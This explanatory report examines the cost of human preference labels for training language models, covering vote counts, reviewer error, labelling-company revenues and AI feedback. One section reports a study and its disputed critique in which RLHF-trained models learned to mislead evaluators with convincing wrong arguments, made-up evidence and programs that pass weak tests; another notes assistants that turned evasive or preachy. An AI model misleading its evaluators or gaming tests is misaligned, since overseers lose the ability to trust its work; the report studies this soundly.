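If A's score is 1 point higher than B's, a teacher picks A 95% of the time with a β of 3, 73% with a β of 1, and 50% with a β of 0. A person's β can vary from pair to pair. A mathematician, for example, may be no better than anyone else at judging a poem.

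Agents trained by always asking the teacher with the highest β did much better than agents trained by asking a teacher at random. Their average reward was 756 instead of 396 for balancing a pole on a cart, and 890 instead of 259 for making a simulated figure walk. The walking result is more convincing, because the pole results varied widely over only five runs.

Some pairs combined clips from different areas, so no single teacher's area covered both clips. Choosing pairs of similar clips raised the walking reward further, to 950, but lowered the pole-balancing reward to 580, possibly because the agent learned little from very similar clips. A lab could likewise lack a single expert for a question about a drug patent, since a chemist and a lawyer might each be able to judge only part of the answer.

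Daniels-Koch and Freedman gave their program each teacher's β in advance, which they say is not possible with real people. A lab has to rely on degrees, work experience and test results instead. The two researchers suggest estimating expertise from a person's answers to similar questions, but collecting those answers also takes paid time, which at expert rates would add noticeably to the cost of each comparison.

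## Why do stronger models make their answers dearer to judge?

Even if the task and the annotators stay the same, a model's answers can become more expensive to judge as the model improves. Its answers to a prompt tend to get closer in quality, so it takes more votes to settle which is better. The mistakes that remain are harder to find, and comparisons of older models' answers become less useful. Better tools offset some of the cost. Nobody appears to have measured how much the cost rises overall.

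### Close answers need more votes

Suppose a lab shows one pair of answers to many people to find out which they prefer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a score difference of 1 means that 73% of people choose the better answer, and about 14 votes are enough to tell that share apart from an even split. At a difference of 0.25, only 56% choose the better answer, and the lab needs about 245 votes. The calculation is:

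votes = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

Here p is the chance that a voter picks the better answer, and 1.96 sets the usual 95% standard of confidence in a two-sided test. The last column uses the $1.50 comparison from the earlier example:

| Score difference | Share choosing the better answer | Votes needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 14 | $21 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 60 | $90 |
| 0.25 | 56% | 245 | $368 |
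| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1,535 | $2,303 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. Even with these numbers, chance would leave about half of such polls short of the standard, so a lab would need at least twice as many votes for an 80% chance of a clear result.

Training a reward model is less demanding because it pools votes from thousands of pairs and doesn't require settling which answer is better in any one pair. If people slightly prefer answers that cite a source, the reward model can learn this from one vote on each of many pairs.

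Near-ties can even be especially informative. The statistical information that one vote gives about the size of a score difference is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a voter picks a given answer. This product is 0.25 when two answers are equally good, 0.20 at a score difference of 1 and only 0.02 at a difference of 4. When almost everyone picks the same answer, another vote barely helps to tell whether the difference is 4 points or 5. But near-ties are informative only if the answers differ in some way. A reward model gives two near-copies almost the same score whatever it has learned, so a vote between them does little to train it.

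Close answers therefore add most to the cost when a lab needs to settle one particular comparison, such as whether a new version of its model beats the old one. Even then, the table may overstate the number of votes needed. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between versions of one model were more lopsided, which at a difference of 0.25 would reduce the 245 votes to about 130. But Chatbot Arena's voters also called a tie more often, in 44% of votes between versions compared with 35% between unrelated models. Allowing for ties, the lab would need about 232 votes to compare two versions and 377 to compare two unrelated models.

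Llama 2's development provides some direct evidence that answers get closer in quality as a model improves. Meta's annotators rated a growing share of answer pairs as nearly equal from one batch to the next.

NVIDIA's data are more mixed. Its annotators rated answers from 0 to 4 for both HelpSteer2 and an earlier dataset, HelpSteer. Wang and colleagues report that average coherence rose from 3.30 in HelpSteer to 3.64 in HelpSteer2, and the standard deviation of the coherence ratings fell from 0.77 to 0.65. But helpfulness ratings became more spread out, with their standard deviation rising from 0.98 to 1.27. One likely reason is that HelpSteer used answers from a single model, while HelpSteer2 took the two answers in each pair from different sources. A lab can use different sources to keep its pairs easy to tell apart, but some of the answers will then be less like those of the model it is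 training.

### Mistakes become harder to find

Readers notice incoherence at once, but they have to check a fluent answer to find a false claim. In HelpSteer2, where most answers were coherent, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness ratings was 0.94, up from 0.85 in the earlier HelpSteer dataset, while the correlation between helpfulness and coherence fell from 0.63 to 0.50. Annotators' helpfulness ratings thus came to depend more on correctness, which takes longer to judge.

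Rare mistakes also take more work to find. Suppose a reviewer spends 50 minutes on each answer and catches every mistake. If one answer in five contains a mistake, finding one takes a little over four hours on average. If one in fifty does, it takes almost 42 hours. A reviewer who misses half the mistakes would need twice as long.

People can miss far more than half. To measure this, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had annotators write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was meant to be hard to detect. Other annotators then listed every fault they could find, with no time limit. They found the planted flaw only 27% of the time. When they also saw eight criticisms written by a language model, they found it 45% of the time. (Each figure has a standard error of five percentage points.)

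The same annotators criticised 54% of the model's own summaries when working alone and 78% with the model's help. The average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Some of the extra criticisms may have been wrong, but help did not make people much less careful. On the misleading summaries, the people who had written them judged 71% of the criticisms made with help to be valid, compared with 73% of those made without it.

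Professional reviewers miss mistakes too. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out problems in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, and others from the same pool reviewed the programs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per program. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did.

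A 50-minute review would cost $12.50 at $15 an hour, and $100 at the $120 an hour advertised for software engineers. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, then because they didn't know particular programming libraries, and finally because some bugs were hard to spot.

Inserted bugs may make reviewing code look harder than it is, since they were harder to catch than the bugs contractors had already reported in ChatGPT's code. But the reported bugs are also a biased sample, because someone had already found all of them.

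The team also examined answers in ChatGPT's training data that an annotator had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a problem in one of these answers, people reviewed the answer alongside the criticism, and in 24% of cases they said the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second annotator rated flawless answers without a criticism, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The gap overstates the benefit of reading the criticism, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had already flagged. It still shows that the original labels contained mistakes that a second look without criticism would mostly have missed.

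### Does training teach models to mislead people?

RLHF could make this worse because it rewards answers that people approve of, including wrong ones that look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having people judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF.

In one task, 35 evaluators hired through Upwork had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long text was correct. They could consult the text and saw the model's choice and its argument. In the other task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. The team sampled 250 questions for each task.

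For the first task, the models learned from one of two reward models, built either on people's judgements of similar arguments or on Chatbot Arena votes. A program was rewarded automatically if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem, which imitated the few simple tests that evaluators tended to write.

| Task and source of reward | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
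|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The trained models produced more consistent arguments for wrong answers and more convincing made-up evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

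The judgements took about as long as before. Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions, and their average time on programs rose only from 540 to 558 seconds. A lab would therefore have paid about the same per label, even though the labels were much worse.

Correcting for these mistakes by collecting more votes would be expensive. If every program were equally hard and evaluators made mistakes independently, the earlier formula implies that it would take about 24 votes to establish whether a program works before training and over 500 after it. With the first reward model for questions, evaluators were wrong more often than right, so under the same assumptions more votes would only make the majority more likely to be wrong.

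Whether ordinary RLHF has this effect is disputed. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that the training program cut the texts very short. By GPT-4o's assessment, about 86–88% of the shortened texts lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the text at all. Under these conditions, a model can learn to sound convincing but can't learn to answer correctly.

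They then repeated the training with the full text, a newer model and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% after training in the original experiment. They did this for only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests on people. When they shortened the texts again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing text therefore can't explain all of the original result.

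The original researchers reply to the critique in a version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that RLHF software commonly shortens inputs, and that they withheld the text from the reward model on purpose because people with limited time can't check long documents either.

The dispute doesn't change the finding that evaluators accepted more of the trained models' wrong answers while spending at least as long on them. It is less clear that a model would learn to produce such answers if it and its reward model had the information they needed. Nobody appears to have repeated the human tests with a model from 2025 or 2026, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

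*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations, which can hide factual errors. More careful annotation seems to reduce this problem. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between an answer's length and its helpfulness rating was only 0.08, down from 0.20 in HelpSteer. But at least two people reviewed each HelpSteer2 annotation, which adds to the cost.

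### Old comparisons lose value

Comparisons between a weak model's answers can stop being useful as models improve, even if they are still correct. Such a comparison may teach a reward model to prefer a coherent answer to a muddled one. A stronger model rarely writes muddled answers, so its reward model has to learn finer distinctions.

Ziegler and colleagues tested the value of fresh labels by training summarisers on 60,000 labels collected in two ways. In one version, people judged only summaries from the original model. In the other, people kept labelling new summaries as the model improved, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times.

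People preferred the summariser trained on fresh labels for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, according to the paper's table of results. The introduction gives 71% for Reddit, but the table is probably more reliable because it describes the test behind its figures. Fresh labels made no clear difference to the style tasks, where the model trained on them won 50% of comparisons for positive style and 52% for descriptive style. The researchers suggest this may be because those tasks need so little data.

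Collecting labels during training was also hard to organise. The program had to pause whenever annotators fell behind, and a bug in any part could stop the whole process. By the time the team identified a careless annotator, the reward model might already have learned from that person's labels. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended collecting labels in batches and training the model between them.

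For Llama 2, Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches and used its latest models to write the answers, so that the reward model would stay accurate on those models' answers.

Preference data becomes a recurring expense when a lab has to keep collecting it. Suppose a lab has 64,000 comparisons, bought at $1.50 each, and replaces a quarter of them at the same price each time it updates its model. The replacements cost $24,000 per update. After four updates, the lab has spent as much on replacements as on the original dataset.

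Wang and colleagues likewise argue that preference datasets need updating as language models become stronger. The table breaks down the RewardBench scores of their Llama 3 70B reward models by type of chat question:

| Training data | Ordinary chat | Hard chat |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dataset | 94.4% | 54.6% |
| OpenAssistant | 91.3% | 59.2% |
| HelpSteer | 93.3% | 59.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | 91.3% | 80.3% |

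The older datasets were just as good for ordinary questions, but on hard ones the model trained on Anthropic's data did little better than guessing. This fits the idea that models learn only the coarser distinctions from old comparisons, although HelpSteer2's more careful labelling probably explains part of the gap.

HelpSteer2 also took more work to annotate than HelpSteer. Its answers were three times as long, and an average of 3.41 people rated each one instead of a single person. Annotators therefore read about ten times as much answer text in total for each answer rated, though the prompts were shorter. Stronger models explain only part of this increase, because NVIDIA added annotators to get more reliable ratings.

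### What pulls the cost down

Stronger models are also better at helping people judge their answers. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, annotators who had help from a model took slightly longer because they wrote more criticisms, but they also found more flaws. They examined 2.2 misleading summaries for each planted flaw they found, compared with 3.7 when they worked alone. If each summary took about the same time with or without help, the help reduced the human work per flaw by about 40%.

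AI help can also introduce mistakes, since CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with it wrote more complete reviews than contractors alone, and reported fewer nonexistent problems than CriticGPT did by itself.

McAleese and colleagues found that model-written criticism gave contractors no significant help in judging solutions to difficult competition problems. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working program from a pair, without running either. The team had sampled many attempts from the model to find working solutions, and suspected that critics given much less compute could not spot the bugs in the failed attempts.

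Automatic tests can replace human checking for some of this work. Larger reward models also learn more from the same labels. In HelpSteer2, using a base model with 340 billion parameters instead of 70 billion raised the RewardBench score by 3.2 points. For a task such as making a story more cheerful, a reader has no facts to check, so there is less reason to expect judging to take longer as models improve.

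### Is there a measured curve?

Nobody appears to have published a curve of annotation cost against model capability. A lab could draw one by giving the same prompts to several generations of models, having equally skilled annotators judge the answers, and recording the annotators' time, pay and accuracy. McAleese and colleagues note that few long-term studies track contractors' productivity when models help them.

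The closest evidence comes from Saunders and colleagues, who had people look for faults in summaries written by five models of increasing capability. People found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the weakest model's summaries, but in over 30% of the strongest model's. That difference could arise because the strongest model wrote better summaries, even if they were no harder to judge.

Another result suggests that the faults became harder to identify. The team had models criticise only summaries in which people had found a fault, and the criticisms were helpful less often when a stronger model had written the summary. But as models got stronger, their ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster than the summaries became harder to criticise. The study doesn't report how the time people spent varied with the model's strength, so its results can't be converted into a cost.

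The indirect evidence supports a rising cost per correct judgement on tasks that need careful checking, unless better tools offset the increase. It doesn't support any particular rate, such as a doubling with each model generation. The increase may not show in the price per label. In Wen and colleagues' programming test, evaluators spent only 3% longer on each program after RLHF, but their error rate rose by 46%.

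## How large is the bill for human data beside the bill for computing?

AI labs may well spend more on human data than on the computing for a model's final training run, but they seem to spend much less on human data than on computing as a whole. In 2022, InstructGPT's developers wrote that their data and training cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did. Zhu and Kang argue in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that human data has since become the larger expense. They estimate that data-labelling companies' revenue in 2024 was about 3.1 times the computing cost of training a set of leading models.

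### Where the figure of 3.1 comes from

For the cost of human data, Zhu and Kang added up revenue estimates for companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. For computing, they added up the reported training costs of top models released in 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2. They counted only the marginal cost, meaning the computing for each final training run, and left out the cost of building data centres and of the research that comes before the run.

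The revenue figures look plausible. Scale AI took in about $870 million in 2024, according to a Bloomberg report that Zhu and Kang quote. Surge AI took in over $1 billion, according to a Reuters report summarised in OODA Loop's *Scale AI’s bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion*. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue was $34.6 million at the end of the year. The total is about $1.9 billion. At a ratio of 3.1, that implies about $615 million of computing, or roughly $100 million for each of the six models.

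But the two totals don't cover the same work. The revenue comes from all of the companies' customers, including any who weren't involved in these models. Even a lab's own purchases in 2024 could have gone into later models, tests of finished models or unsuccessful experiments. The computing total excludes all experiments. On the other hand, the revenue total leaves out annotators whom labs employ directly and any suppliers that Zhu and Kang did not count.

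The table shows how the ratio changes if only part of the revenue belongs to these models, or if developing them took several times as much computing as the final runs. The percentages and multiples are only illustrations:

| Revenue that belongs to these models | Final runs only | 3 times as much computing | 10 times as much computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| Half | 1.6 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
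| A quarter | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They say the 88-fold increase was largely due to Mercor, and they don't expect such growth to continue.

Mercor was too small to have had that effect on total spending. By Sacra's estimates, its annualised revenue rose by about $34 million during 2024, which is less than 2% of the $1.9 billion total. If that total had grown 88-fold, all these companies together would have earned only about $22 million in 2023. The 88-fold figure shouldn't be read as the growth of the market. It may be some kind of average of the companies' separate growth rates, which one tiny company can dominate.

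### Two cases with a guessed price

Zhu and Kang also estimate the cost of data for two models whose developers published the amount of training data and the cost of computing. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, was trained on about 140,000 samples with $500,000 of computing. SkyRL-SQL, which turns questions into database queries, was trained on 600 samples with $360 of computing. If a sample costs about $100, as Zhu and Kang assume, the data cost 28 times as much as the computing for MiniMax-M1 and 167 times as much for SkyRL-SQL.

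Lower prices change the result considerably:

| Price per sample | MiniMax-M1 data | Data ÷ computing | SkyRL-SQL data | Data ÷ computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $14 million | 28 | $60,000 | 167 |
| $10 | $1.4 million | 2.8 | $6,000 | 17 |
| $1 | $140,000 | 0.28 | $600 | 1.7 |

Zhu and Kang point out that even at $10 a sample, data would cost more than computing. The two costs would be equal at $3.57 a sample for MiniMax-M1 and at 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL.

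At $111 an hour, $100 buys 54 minutes of an expert's time. That seems reasonable for writing a difficult new problem and checking its answer, but expensive for reviewing an existing one. Zhu and Kang describe the $14 million as what it would have cost to have people label the data rather than take the labels from another model, and MiniMax is not known to have paid that much.

The computing figures are low because they appear to leave out pretraining. Nobody could pretrain a language model that matches GPT-4o for $360, so SkyRL-SQL must have started from an existing model, and MiniMax-M1 probably did too. The ratios therefore compare the cost of data with the cost of only the last stage of training. They are most relevant to a company that adapts a model someone else has already paid to pretrain. In *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring* (Goldman, 2024), the head of the labelling start-up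 Snorkel AI says that data work can take up 80% of corporate customers' time and AI budget, though his company has an interest in saying so.

These samples are also problems with answers that a program can check, rather than preference comparisons, so the model can attempt each one many times without anyone paying for another judgement. If MiniMax had bought 140,000 comparisons at the $1.50 used in earlier examples, they would have cost $210,000, or 42% of the computing bill. At the $253 calculated earlier for a comparison judged by three experts, the cost would have been about $35 million, or 71 times the computing bill.

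### The cost of writing the training text

Kandpal and Raffel (2025) get much higher ratios in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* because they estimate the cost of paying people to write a model's training text from scratch. For 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, they put this cost at 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training, though some models fall outside that range. Their estimate is 300 times for GPT-4 and 6,000 times for DeepSeek-V3.

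The estimate assumes that people write 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That is about 0.2 cents a word, or $2.1 billion for a trillion words. Both assumptions were deliberately chosen to keep the estimate low. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write by this method, but its 15th edition cost $32 million before printing.

Kandpal and Raffel's argument is about what developers owe writers, and it has little bearing on what labs pay annotators. Developers took most of the text from the web for free, so almost nobody has paid the estimated amount. The estimate also covers pretraining text, which has a low price per word but runs to trillions of words. At their rate, one $1.50 comparison costs as much as 700 words of text.

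The cost of replacing the text may overstate even what writers are owed. Many models train on the same web pages, which people usually wrote for other readers. If every developer paid the full cost of writing each page, writers would be paid many times for the same work. Kandpal and Raffel themselves suggest royalties as an alternative to paying everyone in advance.

### What labelling companies earned in 2025 and 2026

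Revenue figures for the labelling companies vary in quality. The best is Mercor's for the first half of 2026, which The Information took from the company's financial documents. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, has since claimed a much higher rate of sales in a post quoted in NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* (Hornstein and Weinberg) reports on Handshake, a former job site for graduates that now supplies experts to AI companies. *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) gives a 2025 revenue figure for Surge AI without a source.

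| Company | Period | Revenue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | 2025 | $2 billion | company forecast, reported by Bloomberg |
| Surge AI | 2025 | $1.4 billion | unconfirmed |
| Mercor | 2025 | about $361 million | calculated from The Information's figures |
| Mercor | first half of 2026 | $614 million | from financial documents |
| Mercor | late 2026 | $3 billion a year | company claim, based on one month |
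| Handshake | latest reported | nearly $1 billion a year | press report, based on a recent rate |

Scale AI may have missed its forecast. Customers stopped working with it after Meta bought 49% of the company in June 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

Annualised figures multiply a recent month's sales by twelve, so they can overstate what a fast-growing company sold over the year. Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue reached $760 million at the end of 2025, more than twice what the company billed that year. The $3 billion claim is likewise based on $250 million of sales in a single month.

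The contractors who do the work receive 60–70% of what Mercor bills, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. A lab's cost is still the full amount billed.

Mercor says it pays contractors over $4 million a day, at an average of $111 an hour, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. That would buy about 36,000 hours of work a day, nearly twice the roughly 20,000 hours that the human feedback behind InstructGPT took in total.

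### Beside a lab's whole computing bill

Anthropic's prospectus for its planned share sale, filed in October 2026, shows that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The article estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models, with most of the rest spent on serving customers.

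About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the same six months, or $559 million, came from companies that build foundation models. That equals 6% of Anthropic's total computing bill, or at most 9% of the part for training, research and internal use. These percentages aren't an estimate of Anthropic's own spending on human data, because Mercor also sells to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Anthropic also buys from other suppliers.

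Adding the highest figure in the table for each of the four companies gives a more generous total of about $7.4 billion a year, or $3.7 billion in six months. Even if Anthropic had bought everything these companies sold, it would have spent only about 62% as much on human data as on computing for training, research and internal use. To reach Zhu and Kang's ratio of 3.1, it would have had to spend $18.4 billion on human data, more than its entire revenue of $16.3 billion for the period.

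This doesn't disprove Zhu and Kang's estimate, because they compared data with final training runs. Their ratio is useful for estimating what one more run would cost when the computers and research already exist. But it doesn't show that human data is an AI lab's largest expense.

It is harder to tell whether spending on data is growing faster than spending on computing. Mercor's sales in the first half of 2026 were 3.4 times its half-year average for 2025. Anthropic's computing bill was 2.5 times its own half-year average, based on the $7.3 billion for 2025 reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. But some of Mercor's growth may have come from customers who left Scale AI, which would not increase total spending on human data.

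### How much of the money buys comparisons?

Labs' spending on human data has grown since InstructGPT, but the suppliers' revenue figures don't separate preference comparisons from other work. Mercor sells evaluations as well as training data, and *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) describes a growing business with companies outside the AI labs. According to Dagens PS, Mercor's experts write medical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems that are hard enough to make a model fail, then correct its answers. Sacra reports that Surge AI's business includes managing complex RLHF projects, but Sacra's revenue estimate covers the whole company.

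Even if we knew how much the labs spent on comparisons, it would be hard to work out how many they bought. The whole $559 million would have paid for about 373 million comparisons at $1.50 each, or 2.2 million at $253. A tenth of it would have paid for about 37 million at the lower price or 220,000 at the higher one, which is fewer than the 1.4 million Meta collected for Llama 2 in 2023.

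## How did the cost of human labels lead to feedback from AI models?

A language model can now compare two answers for about a cent, while having a person compare them costs a dollar or more. Using these AI comparisons for reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Researchers outside the big labs adopted it largely because they couldn't afford large human datasets. Anthropic, which pioneered it for chatbots, had several other reasons and kept using human labels alongside it.

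### Why Anthropic tried it

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) give four motives for using feedback from AI models. They wanted to see whether AI systems could help supervise other AI systems, including ones that might eventually outperform people. They wanted an assistant that explained its objections to a harmful request instead of giving a canned reply. They wanted to state the aims of training in a short list of principles, because nobody can read tens of thousands of labels and work out their combined effect. They also wanted to be able to change those aims without collecting new labels each time.

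Only the last of these is directly about the cost of labels, and it concerns time as much as money. The team had just run into this problem with Anthropic's earlier assistant, which learned to be evasive because annotators rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. Fixing this with human labels would have required new instructions for annotators and a new set of harmlessness comparisons. The old set had about 44,000 comparisons, which would cost about $66,000 to replace at the $1.50 per comparison used in earlier examples. With written principles, the team could edit a few sentences instead. When some of the new models became preachy, the team rewrote principles to discourage accusatory answers, and this seemed to help.

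Anthropic's explanations for a wider audience put more weight on cost. Its page on Claude's constitution, the list of principles for its chatbot, lists three shortcomings of human feedback: people may have to read disturbing material, they struggle to keep up as answers become more numerous and complex, and reviewing takes time and resources that many researchers lack. An Anthropic policy memo calls using AI feedback "much less time- and resource-intensive" than collecting tens of thousands of human labels. Neither document gives a price. By 2026 cost had become the standard explanation, and a statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), introduces RLAIF as a response to the expense of human annotation.

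### How Constitutional AI works

The process started with a model that Anthropic had trained through RLHF only to be helpful, so it often complied with harmful requests. The team gave it prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. After each answer, a program picked one of 16 principles at random and prompted the model to criticise its answer using that principle, then rewrite it. In one example, the model first recommended an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The criticism was that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and the revised answer advised against it.

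The program repeated this cycle of criticism and revision four times for each prompt. The team then trained a fresh model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. Large models did about as well when they revised their answers without criticizing them first.

The newly trained model then generated two answers to each harmful prompt for comparison. Another language model, the feedback model, received the conversation, a principle for choosing the less harmful answer, and the two answers, marked (A) and (B). The team recorded how likely the feedback model was to reply with each letter. If it gave (A) a probability of 0.42 and (B) 0.18, with the rest spread over other words, dividing each by their sum, 0.60, gives 70% for (A) and 30% for (B).

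These percentages form a soft label. A human choice is a hard label, 100% for the winner and 0% for the loser. With a soft label of 70%, the reward model's penalty becomes:

penalty = −0.7 × ln P(A preferred) − 0.3 × ln P(B preferred)

This penalty is smallest when the reward model also gives A a 70% chance, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means a score difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With a hard label, the penalty keeps shrinking as the scores move further apart, so training pushes them apart even when the answers are nearly equally good. Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels than with hard ones.

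Soft labels would be very expensive to collect from people, because estimating that 70% of annotators prefer A, to within ten percentage points, takes about 81 votes on the same pair. The feedback model produces its percentage in a single pass, but that percentage measures the model's confidence, which may not match the share of people who would prefer A.

The team also had the feedback model reason in writing before choosing. This reasoning usually ended clearly in favor of one answer, so the model's probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. Models trained on such labels gave more extreme responses. The team got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which caps the target score difference at 0.41.

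From here the process is the same as RLHF.

### How much human data was left

The reward model learned from both kinds of label:

| Material | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts designed to provoke harm | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 0 | 182,831 |
| Helpfulness comparisons | 135,296 | 0 |

People supplied 43% of the comparisons. The new assistant used no human labels for harmlessness, but it used more for helpfulness than the earlier assistant did, so the total number of human comparisons fell by only about 16%, from 162,000.

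Even that saving was hypothetical, because Anthropic already had the human harmlessness labels and used them to train a model for comparison. The company would save money in later projects, or whenever it changed its definition of harmless.

People also provided the feedback used to train the initial helpful model. Researchers wrote the principles and worked examples, and crowdworkers made 18,409 comparisons to evaluate 24 versions of the models.

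Those crowdworkers found the models trained on AI feedback less harmful than the ones trained on human harmlessness labels. This is weaker evidence for AI labels than it looks, because the models trained on human labels were judged by a different standard from the one used to train them. The evaluation instructions told crowdworkers to prefer thoughtful replies to evasive ones when both were harmless, while the older human labels were collected when crowdworkers favored evasive replies. A fair comparison would have needed new human labels collected under the new instructions, and the method was meant to avoid that expense.

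### AI labels and human labels on the same pairs

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared human and AI feedback more directly. The Google team used three existing datasets of human choices, covering Stiennon and colleagues' summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations. For each dataset, they trained one reward model on the human choices and another on a large PaLM 2 model's choices between the same answers. They then trained a small PaLM 2 model with each reward model and had people judge the results.

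PaLM 2 compared every pair of answers twice, once in each order, because position can affect which answer a language model picks. The team averaged the two results into a soft label.

| Measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
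| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Replies rated harmless | 76% | 88% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 78% | 91% |

The small differences on summaries and helpfulness were not statistically significant. When people saw answers from both trained models side by side, they chose the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpfulness. On harmlessness, AI labels did significantly better. (The starting model's replies were harmless 64% of the time.)

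The AI labels did this well even though the reward models trained on them were worse at predicting human choices. On summaries, the reward model trained on AI labels matched 74.2% of new human choices, compared with 79.3% for the one trained on human labels. On helpfulness, the figures were 67.8% and 76.0%. Some of that gap is expected, because the same annotators produced the test labels and the human training labels. Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy at predicting human choices is an imperfect guide to its usefulness.

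They also trained a summariser on both sets of labels, and it did no better than one trained on human labels alone. A lab that already has human labels may therefore gain little by adding AI labels for the same pairs. The team thought a much larger set of AI labels might still help, since these cost so little, but left that for later work.

Their cost estimate was 6 cents for an AI label and 67 cents for a human one. The AI figure assumes 830 tokens of reading and 61 of writing, twice over:

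2 × (830 × $0.03/1,000 + 61 × $0.06/1,000) = $0.057

These were OpenAI's list prices for GPT-4 in September 2023, although PaLM 2 did the labelling. For human labels, the team multiplied the price of Google Cloud's annotation service, about 11 cents per 50 words, by an average of 304 words. So neither figure is what Google actually spent. The human figure is at least plausible, because two minutes of work at $15 an hour costs 50 cents before any supplier's charge.

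The estimated price of an AI label may be too low. In the method Lee and colleagues describe, the model first generates its reasoning, then processes the whole prompt again with that reasoning attached before it chooses. The calculation seems to include only the first step. Including the second step at the same rate would raise the price of a label to about 11 cents, or a sixth of the human price instead of less than a tenth.

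### Simulated annotators for cheap experiments

Dubois, Li and colleagues at Stanford (2023) built *AlpacaFarm* so that researchers could test training methods cheaply with AI feedback, then use human labels once they had found a method that worked. The simulated annotators had to copy people's inconsistency as well as their preferences.

The team built 13 simulated annotators by giving several OpenAI models different instructions and examples. To produce training data, it also reversed 25% of their choices at random. Before the reversals, the annotators agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, almost as often as another person did (66%). The reversals would lower the annotators' rate to about 57.5%.

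Deliberately corrupting a quarter of the labels allowed the simulation to reproduce the over-optimisation seen in models trained on human labels. Labels from a single GPT-4 prompt were so consistent that over-optimisation never appeared, which would have led researchers to think they could safely train for much longer.

Simulated labels cost $6 per 1,000, compared with $300 for labels from crowdworkers. Crowdworkers' median pay was $21 an hour, so the 30 cents per comparison covered about 51 seconds of work. Dubois and colleagues report the saving as 50-fold in one place and 45-fold in another. To evaluate finished models, they used a version without added noise, which cost $12 per 1,000 labels, a 25-fold saving. Evaluating one model on 805 instructions cost $242 with crowdworkers and would cost just under $10 with this version.

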